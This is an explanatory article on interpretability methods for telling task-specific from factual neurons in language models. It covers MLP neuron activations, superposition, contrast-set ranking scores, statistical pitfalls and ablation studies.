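# Telling task-specific neurons from factual neurons in language models under superposition

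## What neurons, tasks and facts mean in a language model

Language models are neural networks that produce text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Researchers hope to find task-specific neurons and factual neurons inside them. A task-specific neuron contributes to an operation, such as adding numbers or copying a name, regardless of which numbers or names are involved. A factual neuron contributes to one piece of knowledge, such as Paris being the capital of France, regardless of the task that uses it.

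A common way to search for such neurons is to run a model on two sets of prompts and keep the neurons whose average activation differs most between them. But the two sets usually differ in more than one respect. Arithmetic problems contain more digits than ordinary sentences, and questions about capitals mention more cities. A neuron found this way may therefore help perform the task, or it may only respond to content that is common in the task's prompts. Anyone who removes or edits neurons to change a behaviour needs to know which of these the neuron does.

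### The MLP layer and its neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers. At each token position, a transformer keeps a long vector called the residual stream. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* as the sum of the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer takes the stream as input and adds its output to it. Attention layers move information between token positions. Multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, also called feed-forward layers, work on each position separately and hold about two thirds of a model's parameters.

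An MLP layer consists of thousands of neurons working side by side. Recent models such as Llama and Gemma use gated neurons, for which Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the computation. Leaving out bias terms, and writing $\hat{x}$ for the stream vector $x$ after normalization, neuron $j$ has the activation

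$$a_j = \mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot \hat{x})\,(u_j \cdot \hat{x}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The vectors $g_j$ (the gate weights) and $u_j$ (the input weights) are fixed once training ends, and each dot product measures how strongly the stream points in that vector's direction. Swish is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to $z$ for large positive ones. The first factor therefore works roughly as a switch, while the second sets the sign of the activation and much of its size. Each neuron also has an output vector $w_j$, as long as the stream itself, and the layer as a whole performs the update

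$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \sum_j a_j w_j$$

A neuron can therefore only add a multiple of one fixed vector to the stream. Suppose this vector, $w_j$, points in a direction that makes "Paris" a more likely next token. An activation of 3 adds three times the vector, and an activation of −3 subtracts the same amount. Gerstner and Schütze point out that strong activations of gated neurons can have either sign. The older, ungated design, which Gurnee and colleagues studied, passes a single dot product through GeLU, a similar curve, so its activations barely go below zero.

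Researchers ablate a neuron by replacing $a_j$ with another value, usually zero, the neuron's average, or its value on a different prompt. Setting $a_j$ to zero removes the term $a_j w_j$ from the sum and leaves the rest of that layer's update unchanged. Researchers then check what the model can no longer do.

### Neurons and residual-stream coordinates

Some studies that report on "neurons" do not measure the $a_j$. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) records the output vector of each transformer block (one attention layer plus one MLP layer) and treats every entry as a unit. Llama-3-8B has 32 blocks and a residual stream of 4,096 entries, so this gives 131,072 units, all of which are residual-stream coordinates rather than hidden units of an MLP. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) measures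 MLP neurons, but it also calls the residual-stream units neurons when it summarizes the earlier work.

Zeroing an MLP neuron removes one term from one layer's update, whereas zeroing a coordinate of a block's output removes one entry of a running total to which every attention layer and MLP up to that point has contributed.

Neurons are also more likely than coordinates of the residual stream to have individual meanings. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes applying an arbitrary invertible transformation to a representation like the stream and undoing it in the weights that follow. The model would behave exactly as before, but every coordinate would mean something else, so there is little reason to expect any one coordinate to stand for anything in particular. In an MLP, the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which rules out this kind of transformation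 and somewhat encourages meaningful properties to line up with single neurons. Elhage and colleagues call such a set of axes a privileged basis and mostly reserve the word "neuron" for axes of this kind.

An experiment on coordinates can show that a set of them matters to a behaviour, but not that any MLP neuron does. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues zeroed the same kind of block-output units in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025). They ask whether that level of detail is enough for complex reasoning and suggest looking at hidden activations inside the blocks.

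*On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts neurons a third way, treating each column of the MLP's three weight matrices as a neuron. This gives 835,584 neurons in Llama-2-7B. The total includes 352,256 hidden units counted twice, once for the gate product and once for the input product, plus 131,072 coordinates of the layers' outputs (4,096 for each of 32 layers). Zeroing either product sets $a_j$ to zero, so ablating most of these "neurons" is the same as ordinary ablation of a hidden unit. Ablating the rest is closer to what AlKhamissi and colleagues did, although it removes only one layer's contribution to the coordinate.

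### What an ablation should break

The roles are easiest to define by the damage that ablating a neuron should cause. For example, two prompts can both have "Paris" as the right continuation. The first is just "The capital of France is", which the model can complete only from what it learned in training. The second provides a passage that names Paris as the capital and then asks for the capital, so the model can copy the word.

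A task-specific neuron, which some papers call a functional neuron, is one that the model needs for an operation regardless of the facts involved. For example, if a neuron serves recall, ablating it should impair the model's completion of "The capital of France is" and its answers to all other questions that rely on memory, but leave copying intact. A factual neuron is one that the model needs for a particular fact or entity regardless of the task. A relation neuron lies in between, since the model needs it for one kind of fact, such as capital-of, across many countries. The table gives the ideal pattern for a few prompts.

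| Ablated neuron | Recall France's capital | Recall Japan's capital | Recall Japan's currency | Copy "Paris" from a passage | Copy "Tokyo" from a passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-specific, for recall | fails | fails | fails | works | works |
| Task-specific, for copying | works | works | works | fails | fails |
| Relation, for capital-of | fails | fails | works | works | works |
| Factual, for the fact France–Paris | fails | works | works | works | works |
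| Factual, for the entity Paris | fails | works | works | fails | works |

The last two rows show why the copying prompt is useful. A neuron that stores the link between France and Paris plays no part in copying, whereas a neuron that helps produce the word "Paris" from any source contributes to both recall and copying. Both are factual neurons, but a test that uses only the prompt about France's capital cannot distinguish them from each other, from a relation neuron, or from a general recall neuron, because every row except the second has the same entry in the first column.

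In a real model, the entries would be drops in accuracy rather than complete failures, and removing a neuron that plays a role may cause no drop if other neurons compensate.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, ran a version of this comparison on whole layers. They decoded the residual stream of GPT-2 Medium into its most likely next token after each layer. When the model had to recall the capital of Poland, the top token was "Poland" from layer 15 to layer 18 and changed to "Warsaw" at layer 19. When the prompt already contained the answer, "Warsaw" appeared at layer 16 and there was no "Poland" stage.

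They then removed MLP layers from several models, starting at the top. In BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, removing 24 of them cut accuracy by 73% on a task where the model had to capitalize a colour word, and by 17% on a nearly identical task where it could copy the word unchanged. The same trend held for capital cities. This is good evidence that recall depends on MLP layers much more than copying does. It reveals little about individual neurons, because deleting a layer removes any recall, relation and factual neurons it contains all at once.

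### Capital-of is both a task and a class of facts

Merullo and colleagues describe a model as applying a function, get_capital, to a country. They study this function alongside turning "brown" into "Brown" and putting verbs in the past tense, which makes capital-of look like a task. Liu and colleagues work with triples of subject, relation and object, such as (NVIDIA, company CEO, Jensen Huang), where the capital-of relation is one class of stored facts. *Locating and Extracting Relational Concepts in Large Language Models* (2024) treats "the capital of" as something researchers can separate from any country and use to steer what a model writes about France or Italy.

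Whether a capital-of neuron is task-specific thus depends on how broadly we define the task. The neuron is task-specific if the task is answering questions about capitals, but not if the task is recalling facts from memory, because the model can still answer questions about currencies after the neuron is removed. No experiment can settle this, since we would expect the same ablation results under either definition. Using a separate name for relation neurons at least makes the choice of definition explicit.

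The past tense is similarly hard to classify. Turning "abandon" into "abandoned" follows a rule, but a speaker has to learn the past tense of "go" separately. Merullo and colleagues took an MLP output vector from a single past-tense example and inserted it into unrelated text. This raised regular forms from about the 7th to the 3rd most likely token and irregular forms from about the 6th to the 3rd. At the level of whole layers, the result therefore did not show the split one might expect, with regular forms relying on task-specific neurons and irregular forms on factual ones.

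The same procedure with a capital-city vector made the right capital the top token for 21.3% of countries, in text that did not otherwise suggest a capital. Because the inserted vector was the same for every country, the information that distinguishes Beijing from Warsaw must have come from elsewhere in the model when the procedure worked. This would be expected if the MLP output carried the relation and not the individual fact. But the insertion had no real effect in about 37% of cases, and the results for capitals were weaker in a second model, GPT-J.

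### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

The word "feature" has no settled definition. Gurnee and colleagues use it for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognize, such as being French text or Python code. Elhage and colleagues worry that this excludes properties humans don't yet understand, and lean towards defining a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Researchers usually assume that a network represents each feature as a direction in activation space and adds together the directions of the active features, though *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry. "This text asks for a capital" and "this text is about France" are both features in this sense, so the same activations can contain information about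 both the task and the fact.

A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated features. Gurnee and colleagues found many in the early layers of the models they studied, each active on a large collection of unrelated word sequences. According to *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022), in 1981 Hinton discussed units that respond to multiple features, and neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity. How many neurons count as polysemantic depends partly on whether the observer considers two triggers unrelated or sees both as instances of something broader.

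In superposition, a network represents more features than it has neurons (or, in the residual stream, more features than coordinates). The features cannot all be at right angles to one another, so when one is active, others seem slightly active too, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. A network can tolerate interference when features are sparse, so that each is absent from most inputs and few are present at once. One of their small trained networks had two dimensions for five features. When the features were nearly always present, it represented only two of them, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

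Superposition is one explanation of polysemanticity, the observation that a single neuron responds to several features. If a model represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a model has two neurons and two features, where "asks for a capital" produces the activations (1, 1) and "is about France" produces (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but there is no superposition because there are as many neurons as features. Half the sum of the activations gives the first feature exactly, and half the difference gives the second. A question about the capital of France produces (2, 0), so the second neuron is inactive even though both features it responds to are present.

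Training can also produce polysemantic neurons by accident. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes work by Lecomte and colleagues on networks with room for every feature to have its own direction. Random starting weights can place several features on one neuron, and the rest of training may never separate them. The survey concludes that polysemantic responses alone do not show what caused the mixing. Its geometric definition of superposition also requires feature directions that are not at right angles and a stated decoder that can recover the features. Elhage and colleagues use "superposition" for a stronger claim, that a representation holds more features than it has dimensions. Recovering more features than dimensions would establish this. Gurnee and colleagues, by contrast, call polysemanticity a consequence of superposition. The survey's position is safer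 for claims about a particular neuron.

### Four views of single neurons

AlKhamissi and colleagues hold that researchers can find the units a task depends on by contrasting two suitable sets of prompts. Liu and colleagues, and the earlier "knowledge neurons" researchers they build on, argue that relations or single facts have their own neurons. The method of Han and colleagues reflects the view that researchers should choose neurons by their estimated effect on the model's output, since a neuron can be very active without changing it. A fourth view, which draws on Elhage and colleagues, is that superposition makes the single neuron the wrong unit for both tasks and facts, and that researchers should look for directions across many neurons instead.

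## Selecting neurons by the difference of their mean activations

Finding neurons with contrast sets takes one run of the model per prompt, some averaging and a sort. Suppose a researcher wants to know which neurons a model uses for addition. They write a target set $P$ of addition prompts, such as "27 plus 48 is", and a comparison set $Q$ without addition. They run the model on every prompt, record each neuron's activation $a_j$ at a chosen token position, and compute the difference of means:

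$$\delta_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} a_j(p) \;-\; \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q} a_j(q)$$

The researcher then ranks the neurons by $|\delta_j|$, keeps a top fraction such as 1%, and may remove neurons that are strongly active on almost any prompt. Because the ranking uses the absolute value, neurons with lower activations during addition can also be selected.

In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) proposed this ranking for attributes such as tense, gender and number. They called it Probeless because it needs no probe (a classifier trained to predict the attribute from the activations). Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of a hidden state in M-BERT, a multilingual model. They compared Probeless with two rankings that use probes. A probe restricted to the top-ranked coordinates usually did better when those coordinates came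 from one of the probe-based rankings. But when they shifted the top-ranked coordinates towards the average for another value of the attribute, using the Probeless ranking usually changed the attribute more often and with fewer coordinates.

However, the shifts changed more than the attribute. Shifting 50 coordinates for Spanish gender caused errors in 49% of cases. The model produced the right word with the wrong gender in 37% of cases and made other errors in 12%. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that Probeless finds coordinates the model uses, including some it uses for other attributes.

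### Writing the contrast sets

Neurons that respond to digits will rank high if the comparison set is ordinary sentences. Using prompts like "27 and 48 are" instead mostly cancels out the response to digits, leaving neurons that respond to the word "plus", the operation or the upcoming answer.

Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, looked for a neuron that would make a chatbot character more emotionally guarded. They first compared guarded replies with replies in the style of an AI assistant, but the neurons they selected this way had little effect or made the character sound like a help desk. They then compared guarded and eager replies written in the character's own voice, and increasing one of the resulting neurons made the character more distant. On a five-point scale of distance, one of their model raters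 gave average scores of 1.17 for the unchanged model, 1.50 to 1.83 when they increased random neurons by an equivalent amount, and 2.92 when they increased the selected neuron. They use the ranking by mean difference only to find candidates for such tests.

The comparison set also determines what "specific" means. Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, ranked the neurons of models specialized for mathematics by comparing school maths problems with reading-comprehension questions and everyday dialogue. They left out code because earlier work suggested that mathematics and coding share underlying structure. A neuron that serves both can therefore get a high score for mathematics. This suits their purpose of deciding which neurons a maths model can do without, but a high score would not support a claim that the neuron is specific to mathematics.

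Some researchers use pairs of almost identical inputs. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* uses pairs of acceptable and unacceptable sentences. In *Neuron-Level Differentiation of Memorization and Generalization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024) went further and defined their sets of inputs by the model's behavior. They trained models to add four numbers, but to give a memorized code instead of the sum when the third and fourth numbers formed certain pairs. Swapping the first two numbers changes neither the sum nor the memorized pair, yet it sometimes made the model switch between the sum and the code. They collected such cases and compared the hidden states, again treating coordinates as neurons. The content of the prompts can explain very little of the resulting difference.

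### Choosing the token position

A neuron has a separate activation at every token, so researchers must combine these into one number per prompt. Siam and colleagues average over all tokens of the prompt. This average mostly reflects what the prompt contains. A neuron that responds to digits has a higher average when the prompt has more digits, while a neuron that is active at only one of 40 tokens, with an activation of 8, averages only 0.2.

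They also take absolute values before averaging. A neuron that activates at +2 on every maths token and −2 on every dialogue token would then have a difference of zero, although its signed difference is 4 and it pushes the residual stream in opposite directions on the two sets.

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, record activations at the final token of the prompt, just before the model starts its answer. This seems a better place to look for an operation. But activations there also depend on the last few words and on the particular answer the model is about to give. If the prompts in one set end in question marks and those in the other end in colons, many neurons will differ for that reason alone. Chawla and Dhiman compute their scores by averaging over the tokens of the character's replies, not those of the messages it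 responds to.

### Number of prompts and threshold

With $n$ prompts per set and a standard deviation of $\sigma_j$ within each set, the standard error of $\delta_j$ is $\sigma_j\sqrt{2/n}$. For a neuron with $\sigma_j = 6$, this is 3.0 with 8 prompts per set, about 1.5 with 30, and 0.3 with 800. Even if the neuron does not distinguish the two kinds of prompt, 8 prompts per set will give a difference of 3 or more in either direction roughly a third of the time. With 30 the chance is about 5%, and with 800 it is negligible. In a small experiment, the neurons at the top of the list therefore tend to be ones whose activations vary a lot.

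Sample sizes vary widely across the studies. Chawla and Dhiman used 8 pairs of replies, Fartale and colleagues 30 prompts per set, Siam and colleagues 800 prompts per dataset, and Huang and colleagues between 6,500 and 80,000 pairs. Pairing makes small samples more informative, because whatever the two members of a pair share cancels out.

Keeping a top fraction always yields neurons, even if none of them is related to the task. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 458,752 MLP neurons, the top 1% is about 4,600. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) searched for neurons specific to one or a few of seven languages, and replaced the selected neurons' activations with their average on the other languages. The ratio of damage in the target languages to damage in the others fell steadily as the selected fraction grew.

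Huang and colleagues chose the fraction of coordinates to change by trying several values, because changing too few had little effect and changing too many disrupted the model. This is a reasonable way to choose a fraction for steering, but the fraction that steers best is not an estimate of how many coordinates take part in the behaviour.

### Removing neurons that are always active

*Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) gives a method for finding neurons that are strongly active on almost any text. For each prompt in a diverse set, the method lists the most active fraction of neurons in each block, then keeps the neurons that appear on every list. Researchers can use the resulting set as a filter.

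Subtracting the means cancels activity that is the same on both sets, but a neuron with very large activations can still rank high because of a small relative difference. For example, a neuron that averages 206 on addition prompts and 200 on the others has $\delta_j = 6$, which may put it near the top of the list even though its mean activation differs by only 3%. Filtering can remove such neurons, but it can also remove ones the researcher is looking for. A neuron that helps the model recall facts in general might be active on nearly every prompt in a diverse set, because most texts require some factual knowledge.

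### Dividing by the spread, or multiplying by the output

Consider two invented neurons. Neuron A has an average activation of 3.0 on addition prompts and 0 on the comparison prompts, with a standard deviation of 6.0 within each set. Neuron B averages 2.4 and 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The difference of means is 3.0 for A and only 0.4 for B, so A ranks first. Cohen's $d$ divides this difference by the pooled standard deviation $s_j$ within the sets:

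$$d_j = \frac{\delta_j}{s_j}$$

This gives 0.5 for A and 2.0 for B, so the order reverses. A neuron gets a high $d$ if it separates the two sets consistently, even if the difference in mean activation is small. The score therefore depends on how uniform the prompts are. If all the prompts in each set follow one template, $s_j$ can be tiny, and a trivial difference between the two templates then produces a large $d$.

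The $t$-statistic also depends on the number of prompts. For two sets of $n$ prompts each, $t_j = d_j\sqrt{n/2}$. With $n$ fixed, $t$ and $d$ rank neurons in the same order. Neuron A has $t = 1.9$ with 30 prompts per set, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and $t = 10$ with 800. The neuron is equally selective in both cases, but the extra prompts make the researcher more certain that the difference isn't zero.

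Two other scores increase whenever Cohen's $d$ does, so on the same recorded activations they would rank neurons in the same order as $d$. Siam and colleagues divide the difference of means by the standard deviation over all prompts together, which includes the gap between the sets. For sets of equal size, this gives $d/\sqrt{1+d^2/4}$, or about 0.49 for A and 1.41 for B. Huang and colleagues report differences of means but rank neurons by the correlation between their activation and a label for the two behaviours. For sets of equal size, this correlation is half of Siam and colleagues' score.

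Chawla and Dhiman instead multiply the difference by the length of the neuron's output vector $w_j$, and divide by $m$, the median length of the residual stream vector after that layer:

$$q_j = \frac{\lVert w_j \rVert}{m}\,\delta_j$$

If A and B are in the same layer and their output vectors are equally long, A ranks first again. If B's output vector is more than 7.5 times as long as A's, B again ranks first.

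This length is worth including because the raw difference of means depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. In a gated neuron, one could multiply the input weights $u_j$ by ten and divide $w_j$ by ten without changing what the model computes. This would make $a_j$ and $\delta_j$ ten times as large but leave $d_j$ and $q_j$ unchanged. However, $q_j$ only measures how much the neuron's contribution to the stream changes. Whether that change affects the answer depends on later layers, which gradient-based scores try to take into account.

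### Firing probability and average precision

Fartale and colleagues also score neurons by the difference in how often they fire:

$$S_j = \lvert \Pr(\text{neuron } j \text{ fires} \mid P) - \Pr(\text{neuron } j \text{ fires} \mid Q) \rvert$$

Researchers commonly count a neuron as firing when its activation is above zero. If the activations in the example follow a normal distribution, A fires on 69% of addition prompts and 50% of the others, for a score of 0.19. B fires on every prompt, so it scores zero. If B had averaged 0.2 on addition prompts and −0.2 on the others, its $d$ would still be 2.0, but its firing score would be 0.68.

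This is a serious problem for real neurons. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* compares the full distributions of a neuron's activations in two languages, using the overlap coefficient $\int \min(p(v), q(v))\,dv$, where $p$ and $q$ are the two densities. Of the English-specific neurons it found in three models, 63% to 72% had a negative average activation on English text. An earlier method based on firing probabilities picked 61 English neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, and replacing their activations with the average for other languages increased the model's loss on English by only 0.004. Replacing the activations of the 188 neurons selected by overlap in the same way increased the loss by 1.47.

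Firing probabilities also depend on where in the neuron they are measured. Researchers usually record the gate, $\mathrm{Swish}(g_j \cdot \hat{x})$, which was positive about a quarter of the time in these models. The full activation $a_j$ was positive half the time in every layer and for every language, so its sign provided almost no information. Selecting neurons by the full activation reduced the selectivity of the firing-based methods by 74% to 90% on Wikipedia text, and that of the overlap method by 29% to 37%.

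Average precision treats each neuron as a detector of the target set. The researcher sorts all prompts by the neuron's activation, from highest to lowest, and computes

$$\mathrm{AP}_j = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{k \,:\, \text{prompt } k \in P} \frac{\text{number of target prompts among the top } k}{k}$$

If three target prompts rank first, second and fourth, the score is $(1 + 1 + 3/4)/3 \approx 0.92$. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) applies this score to final-token activations measured before the nonlinearity, following a method Suau and colleagues published in 2020. The score depends only on the order of the prompts, so a neuron with small activations can score as well as one with large ones. However, a neuron that is reliably less active on the target set gets a low score, so the researcher will miss it unless they also run the search with the sets swapped.

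### Predictivity and skill neurons

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, scored neurons by how well they predict the right answer to a classification task. They left the weights of RoBERTa, an older language model, unchanged and trained soft prompts, which are input vectors placed before the text in the position of words. For each neuron and soft-prompt token $t$, they computed the average activation over the training examples. They then used the neuron as a classifier. An activation above this average counts as a prediction of one label, such as "positive review", and an activation below it as a prediction of the other. $\mathrm{Acc}_j(t)$ is the accuracy of these predictions on separate examples. The final score takes the best token $t$ in each soft prompt $T_i$ and averages over five separately trained prompts:

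$$\mathrm{Pred}_j = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\,\max_{t \in T_i}\,\max\bigl(\mathrm{Acc}_j(t),\; 1-\mathrm{Acc}_j(t)\bigr)$$

The inner maximum gives credit to neurons that are reliably less active for the first label.

Wang and colleagues called the top neurons skill neurons. On two datasets of film reviews, the best single neuron predicted the correct label about 92% of the time, as often as the whole model with its soft prompt. This result depended heavily on token position, because they found hardly any highly predictive neurons when they used the average or maximum activation over the words of the review instead. Adding random noise to skill neurons reduced accuracy much more than adding it to random neurons. Skill neurons from one sentiment dataset also mattered more for another sentiment dataset than those from unrelated tasks did.

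This is evidence that the model uses these neurons for sentiment. But the contrast is between two answers to the same task, not between the task and something else. A neuron that contributed equally to judging every review would predict the label no better than chance, whereas one that only represents the verdict would score very well. A skill neuron therefore doesn't necessarily carry out the task. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (Ackermann and Ohmer, 2023) later replicated the finding in RoBERTa and identified skill neurons in the encoder of T5, another older model.

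The table shows how the scores rank neurons A and B, assuming normally distributed activations and sets of equal size. Predictivity is for a single token.

| Score | Neuron A | Neuron B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 3.0 | 0.4 | A |
| Cohen's $d$ | 0.5 | 2.0 | B |
| $t$, with 30 prompts per set | 1.9 | 7.7 | B |
| Difference of means × length of $w_j$ (0.2 for A, 2.0 for B) | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
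| Difference in firing probability | 0.19 | 0 | A |
| Overlap of distributions (lower is more specific) | 0.80 | 0.32 | B |
| Average precision | 0.63 | 0.92 | B |
| Predictivity | 0.60 | 0.84 | B |

### Half a million neurons and sixty prompts

Fartale and colleagues compared 30 prompts that require recall with 30 that require reasoning in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The model has 28 layers of 18,944 MLP neurons, 530,432 in total. If none of them distinguished recall from reasoning, testing each one at $p < 0.05$ would still select about 26,500. Even if a large effect of $|d| > 1$ were required, about 150 neurons would still pass by chance, assuming 30 prompts per set and normally distributed activations.

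The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false selection below 5%, each neuron here would need $p < 0.05/530{,}432$, or about $9 \times 10^{-8}$. Fartale and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of the activations, and required a "Bonferroni-corrected" $p$ below 0.0001 as well as $|d| > 1$. Roughly a third of the neurons passed. It is unclear whether they applied the 0.0001 cut-off before or after correcting. If they applied it to the uncorrected $p$-values, it is about a thousand times too lenient for the 5% standard.

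Either way, chance does not plausibly explain this result. An uncorrected threshold of 0.0001 would let through about 53 neurons by chance, while a third of the total is about 177,000. Most of these neurons probably do respond differently to the two sets of prompts, but the difference may have little to do with recall or reasoning. One of the recall prompts asks for the capital of France. The matching reasoning prompt states that Paris is the capital of France and that France is in Europe, then asks what continent Paris is in. Fartale and colleagues describe the sets as balanced in length, but the reasoning prompt here has 17 words and the recall prompt has 6. The reasoning prompt also contains its own answer. A correction for multiple comparisons does not show which of these differences a neuron responds to.

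The calculation also assumes that the prompts are independent. Thirty questions generated from one template provide less evidence than thirty written separately, because any quirk of the template affects all of them.

### Stable selections can still be wrong

Fartale and colleagues checked their selection with five-fold cross-validation, which divides the prompts into five parts and repeats the analysis with each part held out in turn. They counted a component as consistent if it kept its classification in at least 80% of the folds, and the top neurons kept theirs in all of them. This makes it unlikely that those neurons were selected because of a few odd prompts. Some agreement is guaranteed, though, because any two of the five training portions share three quarters of their prompts. And if the reasoning prompts are longer in every fold, a neuron that responds to length will also count as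 consistent.

Changing the prompts while keeping the task the same is more informative. Wang and colleagues had found similarly predictive skill neurons in all five rounds of training. Ackermann and Ohmer then tested sentences that other researchers had altered to mislead models without changing the meaning. The skill neurons were still among the most predictive on the altered sentences in T5, but not in RoBERTa. RoBERTa's skill neurons may have partly responded to wording that usually goes with a label. However, RoBERTa's accuracy fell below chance on all three altered datasets, so the neurons may have matched the model's answers even when those answers were wrong.

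The coordinates that Huang and colleagues selected worked better on a retrained model than on a different task. They had selected these coordinates on a task of inferring a character's colour from a short text, where the model could either reason from the text or repeat a colour memorized in training. After they retrained the model's adapter (a small set of added weights) from a new random start, the same coordinates switched the model from memorized to inferred answers in 62.5% of cases. On the addition task, the coordinates switched the model from the memorized code to the correct sum in only 15.4% of cases.

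## The view that contrasting prompt sets finds task-specific neurons

If two sets of prompts differ only in the operation they require, a neuron whose average activation differs between them must be responding to that operation. If ablating such neurons then impairs the operation, researchers have good reason to call them task-specific. Researchers do not need to know in advance what a neuron responds to.

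A simple model shows how much depends on the matching. Suppose a neuron's activation is the sum of a response to the operation and responses to the prompt's content:

$$a_j(p) = t_j\,o(p) + \sum_k c_{jk}\,f_k(p)$$

Here $o(p)$ is 1 if prompt $p$ requires the operation and 0 otherwise, $f_k(p)$ is the amount of content $k$ in the prompt, such as the number of digits, and $t_j$ and $c_{jk}$ are the neuron's sensitivities. The difference of means is then

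$$\delta_j = t_j + \sum_k c_{jk}\,\bigl(\bar f_k(P) - \bar f_k(Q)\bigr)$$

A neuron might have a sensitivity of 0.5 to addition and 0.4 to each digit. If the target prompts look like "27 plus 48 is" and the comparison set consists of ordinary sentences without digits, $\delta_j$ is 0.5 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.1, and about three quarters of it comes from the digits. If the comparison prompts look like "27 and 48 are", the dig­it contributions cancel and $\delta_j$ is 0.5.

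Matching the two prompt sets does not by itself exclude factual neurons. A neuron that stores the link between France and Paris is used for recall but not for copying. If a researcher contrasts 50 questions about capitals with 50 copying prompts that have the same answers, this neuron's activation differs between the sets for only one of the 50 answers. An activation of 10 on that question adds only 0.2 to the neuron's difference of means, while a general recall neuron with an activation of 2 on every question scores 2. Using many different facts therefore pushes factual neurons down the ranking. A neuron for the capital-of relation will still rank high unless the recall prompts cover several relations.

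The approach comes from brain imaging, where researchers call such a contrast a localizer. To find the brain's language areas, they compare brain activity while people read sentences with activity while they read lists of non-words. Patients with damage confined to these areas have serious trouble with language but largely keep their arithmetic, general reasoning and understanding of other people's beliefs. Neuroscientists rely on strokes and injuries for such evidence, but anyone with a model's weights can ablate the neurons a localizer selects.

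### Sentences against lists of non-words

AlKhamissi and colleagues gave language models the stimuli that neuroscientists use, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, such as "ot momp vo detlerence". They recorded residual-stream coordinates at the final token and ranked them with Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different variances. In ten models, they zeroed between 0.125% and 1% of the coordinates, starting with those most active on sentences, and ran three language benchmarks. As a control, they zeroed the same number of coordinates chosen at random from the rest.

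The average score over the ten models and three benchmarks was 73% before ablation. Zeroing the top 0.125% of coordinates lowered it to 61%, and zeroing the top 1% lowered it to 45%. Zeroing random sets of the same sizes left it at 73% and 71%. In Gemma-2B, zeroing 46 coordinates lowered the average from 70% to 45%. One of the benchmarks, BLiMP, tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to an ungrammatical one, so guessing scores 50%. With the top 1% of their coordinates zeroed, six of the ten models scored within about six points of 50% on BLiMP.

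Favourable choices are unlikely to explain these results, because neuroscientists had designed the stimuli years earlier for a different purpose, the selection used none of the benchmark questions, and the effect appeared in every model. The selected coordinates clearly matter, although ablating a few coordinates with very large activations on any text could cause similar damage.

The operation these coordinates serve is much less clear. Sentences differ from lists of non-words in vocabulary, grammar and meaning. AlKhamissi and colleagues partly separated these by also testing scrambled sentences, which keep the words without the grammar, and grammatical sentences with invented content words. People's language areas respond to both kinds more than to non-words and less than to intact sentences, and the selected coordinates showed a similar pattern. But a coordinate that responds to familiar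 words and one that responds to grammar would both pass the localizer, so the selected set may well contain both.

The coordinates also responded less to arithmetic and computer code than to sentences, which suggests some specificity. However, the ablations did not reproduce what happens in patients. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units cannot understand its input, so it fails every task given as text. We would expect this whether the model needs those units to read or their loss disrupts it in some general way. Narrower localizers might have helped, but those for mathematical and social reasoning, which Jamaa and colleagues later tested on more models, gave mixed results.

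The resemblance to the brain is also inconclusive. Small sets of the selected coordinates predicted recordings from people's language areas better than random sets did, but the advantage was no longer statistically significant at 0.5% and 1% of coordinates, the sizes at which ablation did the most damage.

### Recall prompts against reasoning prompts

Fartale and colleagues classified about a third of their model's MLP neurons as task-specific. They also tested whether disabling the components linked to one ability leaves another intact. Disabling the recall components reduced accuracy on recall by 15% and on reasoning by 2%. Disabling the reasoning components reduced accuracy on reasoning by 14% and on recall by 3%, while control ablations of equal size reduced each by about 2%. Separate sets of task-specific neurons should produce this pattern, which researchers call a double dissociation.

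We can't attribute this result to the neurons, though, because Fartale and colleagues intervened on layers, attention heads and neurons together. The effects are also small. With 30 prompts of each kind, a drop of 15% is four or five questions and a drop of 2% is less than one, so the figures must either be averages over repeated runs or come from a larger set of questions.

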